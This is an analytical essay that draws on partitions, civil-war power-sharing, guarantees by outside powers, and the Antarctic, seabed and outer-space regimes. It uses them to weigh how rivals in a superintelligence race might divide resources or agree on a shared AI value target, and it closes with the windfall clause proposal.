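Czechoslovakia split peacefully in 1993. Czech and Slovak leaders negotiated the terms, kept the existing boundary between their two republics, and divided federal property roughly by population. Neither side seriously claimed the other's land, and nobody had to move. Croatia also left Yugoslavia along an existing boundary, but many Serbs lived on the Croatian side, and the Yugoslav army helped them fight Croatian forces.

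The Czech and Slovak case shows that rivals with little to fight over can divide a country peacefully, but it isn't evidence that the division prevented a war. The two peoples would probably have stayed at peace in one state.

### What kept the peace, and what broke it

Clean separation seems to help, but Eritrea shows that it isn't enough. Separated groups can also split among themselves. After the treaty of 1921 gave most of Ireland self-government, the treaty's supporters and opponents fought a civil war over whether to accept anything less than full independence. If a government received a guaranteed share of the universe's resources, its citizens could also fight over who controlled that share.

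Agreement on the border also matters. Sambanis estimated that ending an ethnic war with a treaty instead of a truce raised the chance of two years' peace by about 12 percentage points. Sides that are ready for peace are also more likely to sign treaties, so the treaties themselves can't account for the whole increase. Still, Ethiopia accepted Eritrea's independence, but the two countries didn't settle exactly where the border ran, and they later went to war over it.

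Some places are hard to partition because they would be useful in another war. Israel took the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 partly because high ground is easier to defend, which makes whoever holds it safer at the other's expense. The two sides could split the land evenly, but not this advantage. In space, launch sites or the Sun's energy might give a similar advantage in the first years of settlement. A larger share of distant galaxies wouldn't compensate a group that had lost the means to defend them.

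A change in relative strength can undo a border that everyone once accepted. Drawing on Fearon's theory, Sambanis argued that both sides learn how strong they are by fighting, which should make them less likely to miscalculate afterwards, but that this knowledge becomes outdated as their strength changes. He suggested that outsiders could keep the peace by preserving the military balance that existed when the war ended.

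### From divided countries to divided galaxies

In one respect, sharing out space should be much easier than dividing a country, because nobody lives in other galaxies. Dividing them would expel no one and leave no minority on the wrong side of a border. It would avoid the suffering that Kumar objected to, and there would be no mixed villages like those that made Kaufmann think partition necessary. But a deal about distant galaxies would not separate groups that feared each other on Earth.

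Rivals in an AI race would be dividing resources before a war, while the statistical studies of partition only cover countries that had already had one. Sambanis compares his method to a medical trial, in which every patient must already have the illness. He therefore left out Czechoslovakia, Singapore and Macedonia, which separated without a war. To learn whether partition prevents wars, researchers would have to compare countries that split peacefully with similar countries that stayed together, including those where nobody fought. The AI rivals would also not have seen each other's strength tested in a war, so each could still overestimate its own.

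Another difficulty is that two years of peace, though a fair test of a ceasefire, is a poor test of a settlement that has to last. India and Pakistan passed it before fighting again in 1965. The dangerous period after superintelligence could also be shorter and harsher than the one after a civil war. Military technology in Cyprus or Kashmir never changed so fast that one side could disarm the other overnight, and the losing side could usually rebuild its army or find a stronger ally. So even if every partition on Earth had kept the peace, that would be weak evidence that a partition would hold when one group was about to become unbeatable.

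Fearon's warning about precedent does apply to dividing up space. If negotiators gave out shares according to how much damage each group could do, groups without a share would have a reason to become more dangerous. Dividing space equally per person would avoid this, but a strong state might prefer to fight rather than accept such a division.

None of these studies compares partition with anything like a shared value target. Chapman and Roeder compare it with keeping the country under one central government, which the winner of the civil war often controls. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl concede that peace under such a government may be more repressive and leave people worse off, even if war doesn't return. An AI that gave weight to everyone's values would rule very differently, so partition's failure to clearly outperform central government isn't evidence for such an AI. These datasets also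 count a defeated minority that stays quiet as a success, although it may have as many reasons to fight as before.

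## Power-sharing governments and outside guarantees after civil wars

Most peace talks in civil wars aim to keep the country whole under a government that the former enemies run together. This is the closest historical parallel to sharing an AI's values. The two sides keep their own values but make one set of decisions for the whole country, and each has to trust that those decisions will reflect some of what it wants.

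### What former enemies share

Political scientists call this power-sharing. Hoddie (2014), in *Managing Conflict after Civil War*, describes four forms, and many settlements combine several of them.

| Form | What the sides share or divide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Seats in parliament, cabinet posts, government jobs | Bosnia has one president from each of its three main groups |
| Military | Places in the army, or the right to keep separate armies | South Africa turned a white force into a multiracial one |
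| Territorial | Self-rule for a region inside the state | Nicaragua's Contra rebels got 23 self-governing zones |
| Economic | Land, money, revenue from natural resources | The Philippine government promised Mindanao part of the revenue from the island's resources |

Colombia came closest to fixing each side's share of power in advance. In 1957, after repeated civil wars, its Conservative and Liberal parties agreed to alternate the presidency every four years and split the seats in congress equally for sixteen years. Both parties kept the agreement, but it gave no share of power to anyone else, and the FARC guerrillas, who fought the state for the next half-century, organised while it was in force.

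Few settlements specify how the parties will make decisions together. Fontana and colleagues (2020) coded 286 political agreements from internal conflicts and found some power-sharing in 67 percent of them. While 66 percent specified who would take part in decisions, only 17 percent specified how they would decide, for example by consensus or by a two-thirds vote. Negotiators can leave the decision rule for the new government to work out, but the builders of an AI with a shared value target would have to settle it beforehand.

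### Whether shared governments last

Hartzell and Hoddie (2007), in *Crafting Peace*, studied 108 civil wars that stopped, at least for a while, between 1945 and 1999.

| How the fighting stopped | Wars | Wars that later resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Military victory | 55 | 32 (58%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| Truce that left the political questions open | 11 | 5 (45%) |
| Deal made with or imposed by outsiders | 4 | 2 (50%) |

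The comparison is biased in favor of negotiated settlements because they became common only in the 1990s, so many had little time to fail before the data ended. By then, Greece had been at peace for fifty years since its government's victory, and Kosovo for seven months since its settlement. Hartzell and Hoddie therefore don't claim that settlements are more stable than victories.

Hartzell and Hoddie's main finding is that peace was more likely to last when the sides had agreed to more of the four forms of power sharing. *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) reports this result for 38 negotiated settlements, using survival analysis, which allows for the different lengths of time each peace had been observed. In the 2007 book, the number of forms was also the most consistent predictor of lasting peace. They contrast the Philippines, where the 1996 settlement with the Moro National Liberation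 Front included all four, with Angola, where several settlements included few or none and soon collapsed.

One explanation is that having several kinds of power-sharing works as insurance. A group with seats in parliament but no officers in the army still has to fear a coup, and some promises go unfulfilled. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) looked at 16 agreements with military provisions. The sides fully carried out those provisions in only half of the cases, and peace had much better prospects where they did.

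Their other explanation is that concessions signal sincerity, since leaders who give up hope of total victory and risk a revolt by their followers probably mean to keep the peace. But this explanation also supports the strongest criticism of the finding. If sincere enemies sign more extensive agreements, those agreements will last longer even if the provisions do nothing, and a mediator who talked insincere enemies into all four forms would gain little. Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, concluded that power-sharing rules don't prevent conflict from recurring, and that how a war ended does more to explain whether a country adopts such arrangements.

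Researchers also disagree about what counts as power-sharing. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, notes that Fearon and David Laitin found only 9 cases after civil wars since 1945, while Hartzell and Hoddie found more than 30 over much the same period. Some datasets record formal rules whether or not anyone follows them. One influential dataset lists Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 among the best examples of inclusive government because its 1960 constitution is technically still in force, even though the island has been divided since 1974.

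Other critics accept that power-sharing can stop a war but object to its later effects. When people get jobs and seats through their ethnic group, politicians have little reason to appeal to voters outside their own. A guaranteed place in government also gives each side more ways to obstruct the other, and it may put people responsible for atrocities in office. Under Sierra Leone's 1999 agreement, Foday Sankoh, whose soldiers had mutilated and raped civilians, was to become vice president and oversee the country's gold and diamonds. He obstructed the peace process until his arrest the following year.

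### Why laying down arms is the dangerous step

The two sides in a civil war must give up their separate armies before they can share power. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argued that this is usually why peace talks fail, because the sides must disarm when there are no trusted courts or police to protect them. Countries that make peace with each other keep their forces, so if one cheats, the other is roughly where it was before.

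Suppose A and B are evenly matched, full control of the government is worth 1, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Each expects 0.4 from war and 0.5 from an equal share of government, so both prefer to share. If B disarms and A doesn't, and A would then win 95 percent of the time, A expects 0.85 from attacking, well above the 0.5 it gets from sharing, and B expects −0.05. B should therefore disarm rather than fight only if it puts the chance of betrayal below about 18 percent.

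The two sides could disarm in small matching steps, but Walter thinks this only postpones the problem. At some point one more step leaves a group unable to defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then. She also thinks many groups would find a plan with a 5 percent risk too dangerous. With these numbers, B would accept a 5 percent risk, so her claim holds only if B considers defeat far worse than losing the prize, below −1.5 on the same scale. People who expect a massacre may well rate defeat that low.

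An outside power can deter A by lowering A's expected payoff from attacking by at least 0.35, and it has to do this only until the new army and government are working. Walter says a promise to do this is credible only if the outsider has its own reasons to care, has enough force to punish either side, and shows that it is willing to use that force, for instance by stationing troops where the rebels assemble to hand in their weapons. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla armies in what became Zimbabwe, called the British and Commonwealth troops at his assembly points "really vital" because they kept the Rhodesian army from attacking.

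In a race for superintelligence, the equivalent of disarming would be closing a rival AI project, or handing over its chips, before the shared AI was running. A government might be satisfied with its promised weight in that AI's final target and still refuse to go unprotected during the months before it started.

### Wars with and without a guarantor

Walter tested her argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The sides held serious talks in 17 of them. Outsiders guaranteed the parties' safety in six of those 17, and all six reached a settlement that lasted at least five years. Only two of the 11 without a guarantee did. If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six would be among the eight successes is about 1 in 440.

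Both exceptions fit her theory. In Colombia and in Yemen in 1970, neither side had a large army of its own to give up, because the fighters were loosely organised peasants or tribesmen whose loyalty the parties could buy. Ethnic wars were no harder to settle than others. Long and bloody wars were more likely to reach negotiations, but a war's length and death toll made no difference to whether the negotiations succeeded.

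Outsiders might offer guarantees only where peace is already likely. Walter answers this objection with cases in which the sides had agreed on everything else. Uganda's government and rebels settled the division of the army and its military council in 1985, but Britain and Canada declined to join the peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the terms. In Chad in 1979, the parties formed a joint government, but the promised African force didn't arrive on time and the war resumed. These cases suggest that guarantees are more than a formality, though the outsiders may have stayed away because they expected failure. Dwyer noted in *Window for Peace* (2017) that nobody had yet systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

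Five years is also a lenient test. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement, which Syrian troops guaranteed, as a success, but most historians date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. She also counts Sudan's 1972 settlement as a success. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed it, but a coup removed him two years later, and the war began again in 1983 after Sudan's president abolished the southern region's self-government. That settlement had some of the most detailed power-sharing terms in her study, including a southern army command split equally between northerners and southerners.

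In her later book, *Committing to Peace*, Walter extended the period she studied to 1992 and argued that settlements need both protection from outsiders while the sides demobilise and guaranteed places in the first postwar government. In her earlier cases, one could partly make up for a lack of the other. Where the settlement left the sides with balanced forces and political vetoes, a weak promise from outside was enough, but where it had few terms about power, outsiders had to send thousands of troops.

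Later evidence on peacekeepers mostly supports her view. Virginia Page Fortna found in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) that the risk of another war fell by more than half when peacekeepers were present. She also found that they tend to go where peace is hardest to keep, which weakens the objection that they succeed because they choose easier cases. Some scholars also credit the expansion of UN peacekeeping for part of the decline in civil wars since the mid-1990s. According to Sambanis, though, formal power-sharing is more common where the UN has intervened, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

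Rwanda is the exception. The 1993 settlement there provided for extensive power-sharing between the Hutu majority and the Tutsi minority. About 2,500 UN peacekeepers supported the settlement, five times the number Walter required for a "moderate" guarantee. Hutu extremists who rejected the deal launched the genocide in April 1994. The governments behind the peacekeeping force were unwilling to fight, and the Security Council responded to the genocide by withdrawing most of the force.

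### Bosnia since 1995

Bosnia combined power-sharing with outside enforcement. The Dayton agreement ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people. It kept Bosnia as one state but divided it into two largely self-governing parts, a Serb republic with 49 percent of the land and a federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats with the rest. The central state has a three-person presidency, and representatives of each group can block laws that they say threaten its vital interests. NATO sent about 60,000 troops. In 1997 the foreign governments overseeing the peace let their envoy, the High Representative, impose laws and dismiss elected officials.

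The war has not resumed. The way the armies were handled fits Walter's theory well, since Dayton let the Serbs keep their army, and the country merged its forces only after foreign troops had made an attack pointless for about ten years. But nobody can say which part of the arrangement kept the peace. Chapman and Roeder counted Bosnia as one of their successful partitions, whereas Hartzell and Hoddie treat it as a negotiated settlement.

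Bosnia's shared state has been bad at making decisions, partly because each group can veto them. If three groups would each accept a given reform with probability 0.6, independently of each other, at least two of them will accept it 65 percent of the time, but all three will accept it only 22 percent of the time. The High Representative, a foreign official appointed to protect the peace agreement, filled the gap by imposing laws himself and so took on some of the governing.

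The constitution also reserves the presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not run, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. Bosnia had still not changed the rule at the end of 2025. Each of the three groups benefits from the rule, and any of them can block a change to it.

In February 2025 a Bosnian court sentenced Milorad Dodik, president of the Serb republic, to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years for defying the High Representative. The republic's assembly passed laws to keep the state's police and courts out of its territory, and the European Union, which had taken over peacekeeping from NATO in 2004, sent more troops. Bosnia's constitutional court struck the laws down, and Dodik lost his office that summer after a failed appeal. In the autumn the Security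 Council authorised the EU force for another year. Foreign troops were supposed to be needed only for a transition after the peace settlement, but they have stayed into 2026, three decades later.

### Bargaining every day or settling the weights once

Ministers in a shared government keep their own values. They renegotiate the deal with each budget and election, and a side that feels cheated can boycott parliament or go back to war. An AI with a merged value target would apply the agreed weights without further negotiation. It couldn't deadlock as Bosnia's parliament does, and no later president could cancel one group's weight as Sudan's president cancelled southern self-rule, so breakdowns of that sort are poor evidence against a shared value target. The failures in Uganda and Chad are more relevant because the sides there agreed on terms but never completed the handover.

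Setting the weights permanently would make the first negotiation harder, though. Extra weight that lasts for a century is worth 25 times as much as the same weight for a four-year term, so each side would have reason to hold out much longer. Colombia's parties could accept an even split partly because it would expire. A group that agreed to the wrong weights also couldn't threaten to walk out later, which is how minorities in shared governments usually get better terms.

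The civil-war record is not evidence about whether values can merge, since power-sharing leaves each side's values as they were and may even harden them. A target like Yudkowsky's would count individual people without having to sort them into recognised groups first, so it could include Sejdić and Finci without anybody's permission. For the same reason, it would offer no seat, veto or regiment to a leader who wanted proof that his group still mattered. The leaders at Dayton spent their time negotiating over those things.

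## Shared regimes for Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space

The leaders at Dayton were bargaining over land their armies had already fought for. Governments agreed on rules for Antarctica, the deep seabed and outer space before anyone could make much money there, as rivals over superintelligence would have to do. The great powers helped write these rules, although they could have taken far more than other countries by acting alone.

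### What common heritage means

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, asked governments to treat the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. He feared that the few countries with the right technology would divide it among themselves and put weapons there. Lawyers usually split the principle into four rules:

- No appropriation: no state can claim sovereignty over the place, and nobody can own it.
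- Shared management: states run it together through a common body.
- Shared benefits: every country gets part of the gains, even if it could never get there itself, and poor countries get special consideration.
- Peaceful use: nobody uses the place for military purposes.

The principle combines elements of both remedies. Governments decide together how to use the place, much as they would under a shared value target, and each then spends its share of the proceeds as it likes.

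A government can accept some of these rules and reject others. Nobody owns the high seas, for example, but a fishing crew owns the fish it catches there. By the same reasoning, a government can agree that nobody owns the seabed or the Moon and still let its companies keep whatever they dig up. Much of the argument since 1967 has been about whether a government can do both. The three regimes commit states to quite different things.

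| | Antarctica | Deep seabed | Outer space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Part XI of the Law of the Sea Convention, 1982, revised 1994 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| Ownership | Old claims on hold, no new ones | No claims | No national claims |
| Mining | Banned | Only under contract with a common authority | Disputed |
| Sharing revenue | No duty | A duty, but no formula yet | No duty to pay |
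| Who decides | The 29 states (in 2025) that do substantial research there | An authority open to every party | Each state, for its own companies |

### Antarctica puts the claims on hold

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica before 1959, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing supplies. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

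The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty didn't settle who was right. They agreed in Article IV that:

1. No government gives up a claim by signing.
2. No government has to recognise anyone else's claim.
3. Nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.
4. Nobody can make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

A country therefore gains no legal advantage by building bases faster than its rivals. In the earlier example of shifting power, B attacked because waiting would have weakened it, but a claimant in Antarctica can wait as long as it likes without weakening its legal case.

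Groups dividing up space could suspend their claims, as the Antarctic Treaty does, as long as they also left the disputed resources alone. Suspending disagreements would be harder for groups choosing shared values for an AI. Britain and Argentina can disagree indefinitely about who owns the Antarctic Peninsula because nobody has to decide, but an AI running a single plan would have to act on some answer.

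The treaty parties also banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Any of the deciding states can inspect any station at any time, which was an unusual concession during the Cold War. When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, the fighting stayed north of the treaty area and both countries kept attending treaty meetings.

The Antarctic Treaty doesn't use the common heritage principle, which Pardo proposed eight years later. Its members never promised to share revenue, and a state can take part in decisions only if it does substantial research on the continent. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations for a regime that would include all countries, and the treaty states refused.

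Interest in Antarctic oil and minerals grew after the oil crisis of 1973. In 1977 the treaty states agreed to hold off from mining, then spent most of the 1980s negotiating a convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. They adopted the convention in 1988, but the next year Australia and France refused to sign it, and it could not take effect without them. In 1991 the treaty states instead adopted the Madrid Protocol, which banned all mining and came into force in 1998.

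This ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. Before 2048, the deciding states can change it only unanimously. From then on, any of them can call a conference to review it. Three quarters of the deciding states, including all 26 that held that status in 1991, would still have to ratify a change, and binding mining rules would have to be in force first.

The United States insisted on a way out. If a conference adopts a change that fails to take effect within three years, any party can leave the protocol with two years' notice. A state that wanted to mine could therefore be free of the ban in about 2053. So far the ban has held, and the deciding states reaffirmed it in 2016. Russian ships have collected seismic data in Antarctic waters. Russia calls this scientific research, which the protocol permits, but the data could also help to find oil.

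### The bargain over the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of rock called nodules, rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, lie on the deep seabed. The main deposits are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In the 1970s several companies expected to be mining the nodules soon. Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires miners to have a contract with the International Seabed Authority, a body that the convention created and that all its parties belong to.

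Developing countries got a promise of money and also a share of the seabed itself. A company from an industrial country has to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company, and the applicant gets the other. The applicant gains nothing by dividing the area unfairly, because it doesn't know which part it will get.

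The United States at first supported sharing the seabed. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed that countries give up their claims to the seabed beyond a depth of 200 metres, treat it as common heritage, and spend mining royalties largely on aid to poor countries. That December the United States voted for a UN declaration that the deep seabed was common heritage, which passed by 108 votes to none.

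Ten years later, with companies investing and the terms of the treaty taking shape, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which allowed the government to license American companies to mine without any international body. Congress disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and taxed future mining to pay for international sharing. The tax was about 0.75 percent of the metals' market value, and it lapsed in 1990 before anyone had mined anything. In 1982 the United States voted against the convention, and most other industrial countries stayed out of it too.

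To bring them in, governments rewrote the terms in the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

| Subject | 1982 terms | 1994 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must offer theirs to the Enterprise at a fair price if it can't buy it elsewhere | No such duty |
| Output | A ceiling, to protect mines on land | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise | Members pay for its first mine | It starts with joint ventures |
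| Payments by miners | Fees and rates written into the treaty | The Authority sets them later, in line with mining on land |
| Later changes | Three quarters of members could eventually change the system for everyone | Dropped |

The ban on claims, the reserved areas and the duty to share benefits all survived. The preamble (available on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database) cites a wish for universal participation and a political shift towards "market-oriented approaches" as reasons for the changes. The new terms apply where they conflict with the old ones, so the International Seabed Authority's *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI* (2025) combines both into one text.

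In 1984 eight industrial countries made their own arrangement to avoid overlapping mining licences. Seven of them joined the convention between 1994 and 1998. The eighth, the United States, signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it. When the Authority's members elected part of its governing Council in July 2026, Italy took a seat on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to the *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks.

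### A duty to share, without a formula

More than forty years after the convention, members haven't decided how to share the money from seabed mining. They are supposed to decide before any mining starts, according to the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore. They could pay each government directly or put the money into a Common Heritage Fund to pay for projects. The main argument for a fund, according to a paper by the International Seabed Authority (2023), is that early revenues would be too small to do much for anyone if split among all governments.

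The International Seabed Authority's finance committee was still comparing the two in July 2026, according to its *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026). The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation, warned the same month that governments might find applying to a fund very different from receiving money that belongs to them by right. A group with a say in a superintelligence's plan could have the same complaint, because it would have to hope for a good decision, whereas a guaranteed share would give it resources to spend.

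The sums may also be too small to share. Suppose mines sold $10 billion of metal a year and paid the Authority 5 percent. Each of the convention's 172 parties would get about $2.9 million from an equal split of that $500 million. But the Authority is also supposed to help developing countries whose mines lose business. At the July meeting, the campaign group Oceans North quoted consultants who thought South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars in tax a year. If each lost $200 million, compensating those four would cost $800 million, more than the entire $500 million.

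In an analysis for Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, little or nothing was left to distribute after costs and compensation. Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but delegates have also begun to worry that there will be little or nothing to share.

The convention has one sharing rule that sets specific rates. Under Article 82, states that extract oil or minerals from their own continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay a percentage of the output to the Authority, which passes it on to the other parties. They pay nothing for the first five years and 1 percent in the sixth. The rate then rises by one point a year to 7 percent in the twelfth year and stays there. A site with steady output for 25 years would pay about 4.8 percent of the total. Poor countries that import the mineral are exempt. The first payments may come from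 Bay du Nord, an oil project off Canada that isn't producing yet, so it isn't known whether governments will pay without complaint.

### The United States licenses its own miners

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining in international waters under the 1980 act. He also asked them to report on whether an international system for sharing the benefits was feasible. Soon afterwards The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through a new American subsidiary. In January 2026 the agency in charge, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), began accepting a single application for both exploration and mining. The Metals Company applied the next day and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive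 Order* (2026).

Other companies followed. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, a study by Alberts and Alegría for the news site Mongabay, found that American licences and applications in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has set aside for mining there. NOAA told Mongabay that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, which states may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The United States never joined the convention, so it isn't breaking a treaty it ratified. The Authority and the European Commission dispute its legal position, and many members of the Authority believe that the ban on taking seabed resources unilaterally binds every state.

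The American applications cover about 80,000 square kilometres of the reserved areas. They also partly overlap with exploration contracts that the Authority granted in 2011 and 2012 to companies sponsored by Nauru (now officially Naoero) and Tonga. Both companies belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and both contracts cover reserved seabed. Some of the seabed that negotiators set aside for developing countries had thus already come under the firm's control. Groups that received distant galaxies but had no means of reaching them could end up in a similar position.

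No one had permission to mine by late November 2026. NOAA had certified one exploration application from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, meaning it considered the company and its plans adequate. Conservation groups sued in September because the agency had kept the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said it expected a decision on certifying its larger application by mid-December, as Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported. An environmental review would follow before any permit.

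The Authority has responded mainly with warnings and requests for information. Its secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned in March 2025 that mining without the Authority's approval would violate international law. In January 2026 she asked 21 contractors to report anything that might breach their contracts, and none of them reported anything.

The Nauru and Tonga companies then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court set up under the convention, complaining that it had treated them as possible rule-breakers without telling them why. On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to give them the information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) describes this challenge to the regulator as the chamber's first contested case.

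Two days later the Council extended the Nauru company's exploration contract. Several governments stressed that the extension did not decide the inquiry, but Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) called it a reward. The full membership then failed to agree to ask the chamber what the law requires members to do about mining outside the regime. China and Russia supported the idea in principle, but many others wanted more time to consider the questions, so members will discuss it again in 2027.

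### Outer space without an authority

More than 110 states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, including every major space power. Under Article II, no state may appropriate outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". Allocating galaxies to governments would require changing that rule. Article I requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, but they don't have to pay anything to do so. Each government supervises its own companies. A state can inspect another's Moon base only if it gives notice and allows similar visits in return.

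The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to add the missing parts. Its parties accept that the Moon and its resources are common heritage, and they promise to set up a system for sharing the benefits when extraction "is about to become feasible". That would postpone the bargaining until everyone could see who was ahead. No country that has launched its own astronauts has joined. Saudi Arabia left at the start of 2024, about eighteen months after it signed the American-led Artemis Accords, leaving 17 parties.

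In 2015 Congress gave American companies the right to own and sell whatever they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In 2020 President Trump rejected the Moon Agreement in an executive order and denied that space is a global commons. That year NASA agreed to pay one company $1 for some Moon dust, to establish that such a sale was lawful.

The Artemis Accords, also from 2020, are legally non-binding principles that about 60 states had signed by the start of 2026. The signatories affirm that extracting resources isn't in itself the national appropriation that the 1967 treaty forbids. They also plan "safety zones" around their activities, where other states should give notice and coordinate. China and Russia haven't signed and are planning a Moon base of their own.

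Safety zones could matter most near the Moon's south pole, where a few places have nearly constant sunlight and ice nearby. In August 2025 NASA's acting head ordered faster work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon, partly because the first country to put one there could declare a keep-out zone. A UN working group is due to recommend principles on space resources in 2027, but they will probably be voluntary.

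### Whether sharing promises last once a resource pays

A sceptic would say that states promise to share a resource while it is out of reach and change the terms once they can profit from it. Suppose, for example, that ten countries are equally likely to be the one that learns to mine a deposit worth 100, and they agree that the miner will divide half of it equally among all ten. The miner ends up with 55 and the others with 5 each. Beforehand, each country's expected share is 10 with or without the agreement, but the agreement guarantees it at least 5. Once one country has learned to mine, it would gain 45 by breaking the agreement.

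The United States backed sharing the seabed's resources in 1970, gave itself a way to avoid sharing them in 1980 when its companies were preparing to mine, and began to use that option seriously in 2025. Its policy on space followed a similar course.

While negotiating Part XI, coastal states also gave themselves exclusive rights to the fish, oil and minerals within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and in some places to the minerals of the continental shelf beyond that. This put most of the known offshore oil outside the common heritage, and nobody could yet extract the remaining resources, which they agreed to share.

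But governments weakened the seabed terms in 1994, when metal prices had been low for years and mining looked further off than it had in 1982. Industrial countries objected to the system itself, which they saw as a planned economy controlled by a majority of poorer states. The weak prospects for mining may even have made the change easier, since developing countries were giving up income they no longer expected soon.

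As interest in Antarctica's minerals grew, the treaty states adopted a voluntary pause on mining, then drafted a mining code, and finally banned mining completely. But they gave up little by banning it, because no company had found a deposit worth mining there.

Profit doesn't explain the American move in 2025 very well either. The Metals Company is still working on its commercial equipment and looking for plants to process the metal, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion article that supports the project. The government's main aim is to depend less on China, which refined 78 percent of the world's cobalt in 2024. Rivalry can apparently undo a sharing arrangement before anyone profits from the resource, and a race for superintelligence would involve rivalry from the start.

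Governments have kept making such promises. In 2023 they adopted a treaty on life in the high seas, which came into force in January 2026. It requires members to share the benefits from marine genes, and companies already sell a few drugs that come from sea creatures. Rich members must pay into a fund every year, whether or not anyone makes a profit. The amounts are small, which may be why they agreed. But even small dues can go unpaid. By June 2026, 49 members of the Seabed Authority were at least two years behind, although the unpaid total from all past years was only about $570,000.

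Nobody has yet mined Antarctica, the deep seabed or the Moon commercially, so this evidence doesn't show how well the three regimes would hold up once mining began. It does show what states do as mining seems to get closer. The United States, the world's largest economy, stayed out of the seabed regime, but nearly all other countries remained in it.

Those who stayed in the seabed regime had reasons that might not apply to superintelligence. A mining company needs buyers, insurers and ports, and a country that ignored the rules could find its metal hard to sell and its investors in court. The Metals Company has kept its contracts with the Authority while applying to Washington, which suggests that it still values international approval. If a superintelligence could supply everything its owner needed, the owner would have much less to lose by leaving.

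## Windfall clauses and models of a shared prize

A windfall clause is a company's pledge to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. It would set the company's share in advance, whereas seabed miners know that they will owe the Authority a share of their income but not how large a share. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) how AI companies could make such a pledge legally binding.

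### What the winner would owe

The clause is a contract between the company and a distributor, a body that would receive the money and spend it or pass it on. The amount depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a percentage of world output. The clause uses a percentage instead of a simpler dollar threshold because AI might make the whole economy grow so fast that a dollar figure would soon become outdated. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

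| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% |
| 1 to 10% | 20% |
| 10 to 100% | 50% |

Suppose a company's profits equal 5 percent of world output. In a world economy of $100 trillion, that is $5 trillion a year, and the company owes:

- nothing on the first $100 billion;
- 1 percent of the next $900 billion, or $9 billion;
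- 20 percent of the remaining $4 trillion, or $800 billion.

The total is $809 billion, about 16 percent of the company's profits. Split equally among eight billion people, that would be about $100 each a year. Even a company whose profits equalled the world's entire output would give away only 47 percent of them.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. They found no company in history with profits above 1 percent of world output, the level they treat as a windfall. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, and among existing companies only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had reached the second bracket. The tiny rate in that bracket would let the distributor practise with small sums. It would also make it harder for a company that had been paying for years to claim the promise was never serious.

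The windfall clause proposal leaves open who would distribute the money. The distributor might pay every country the same amount, pay every person the same amount, or help poorer countries first. The public might elect some of its managers. Companies would sign the clause more readily if they had a say in the spending, but the clause is partly meant to limit the influence of very rich companies.

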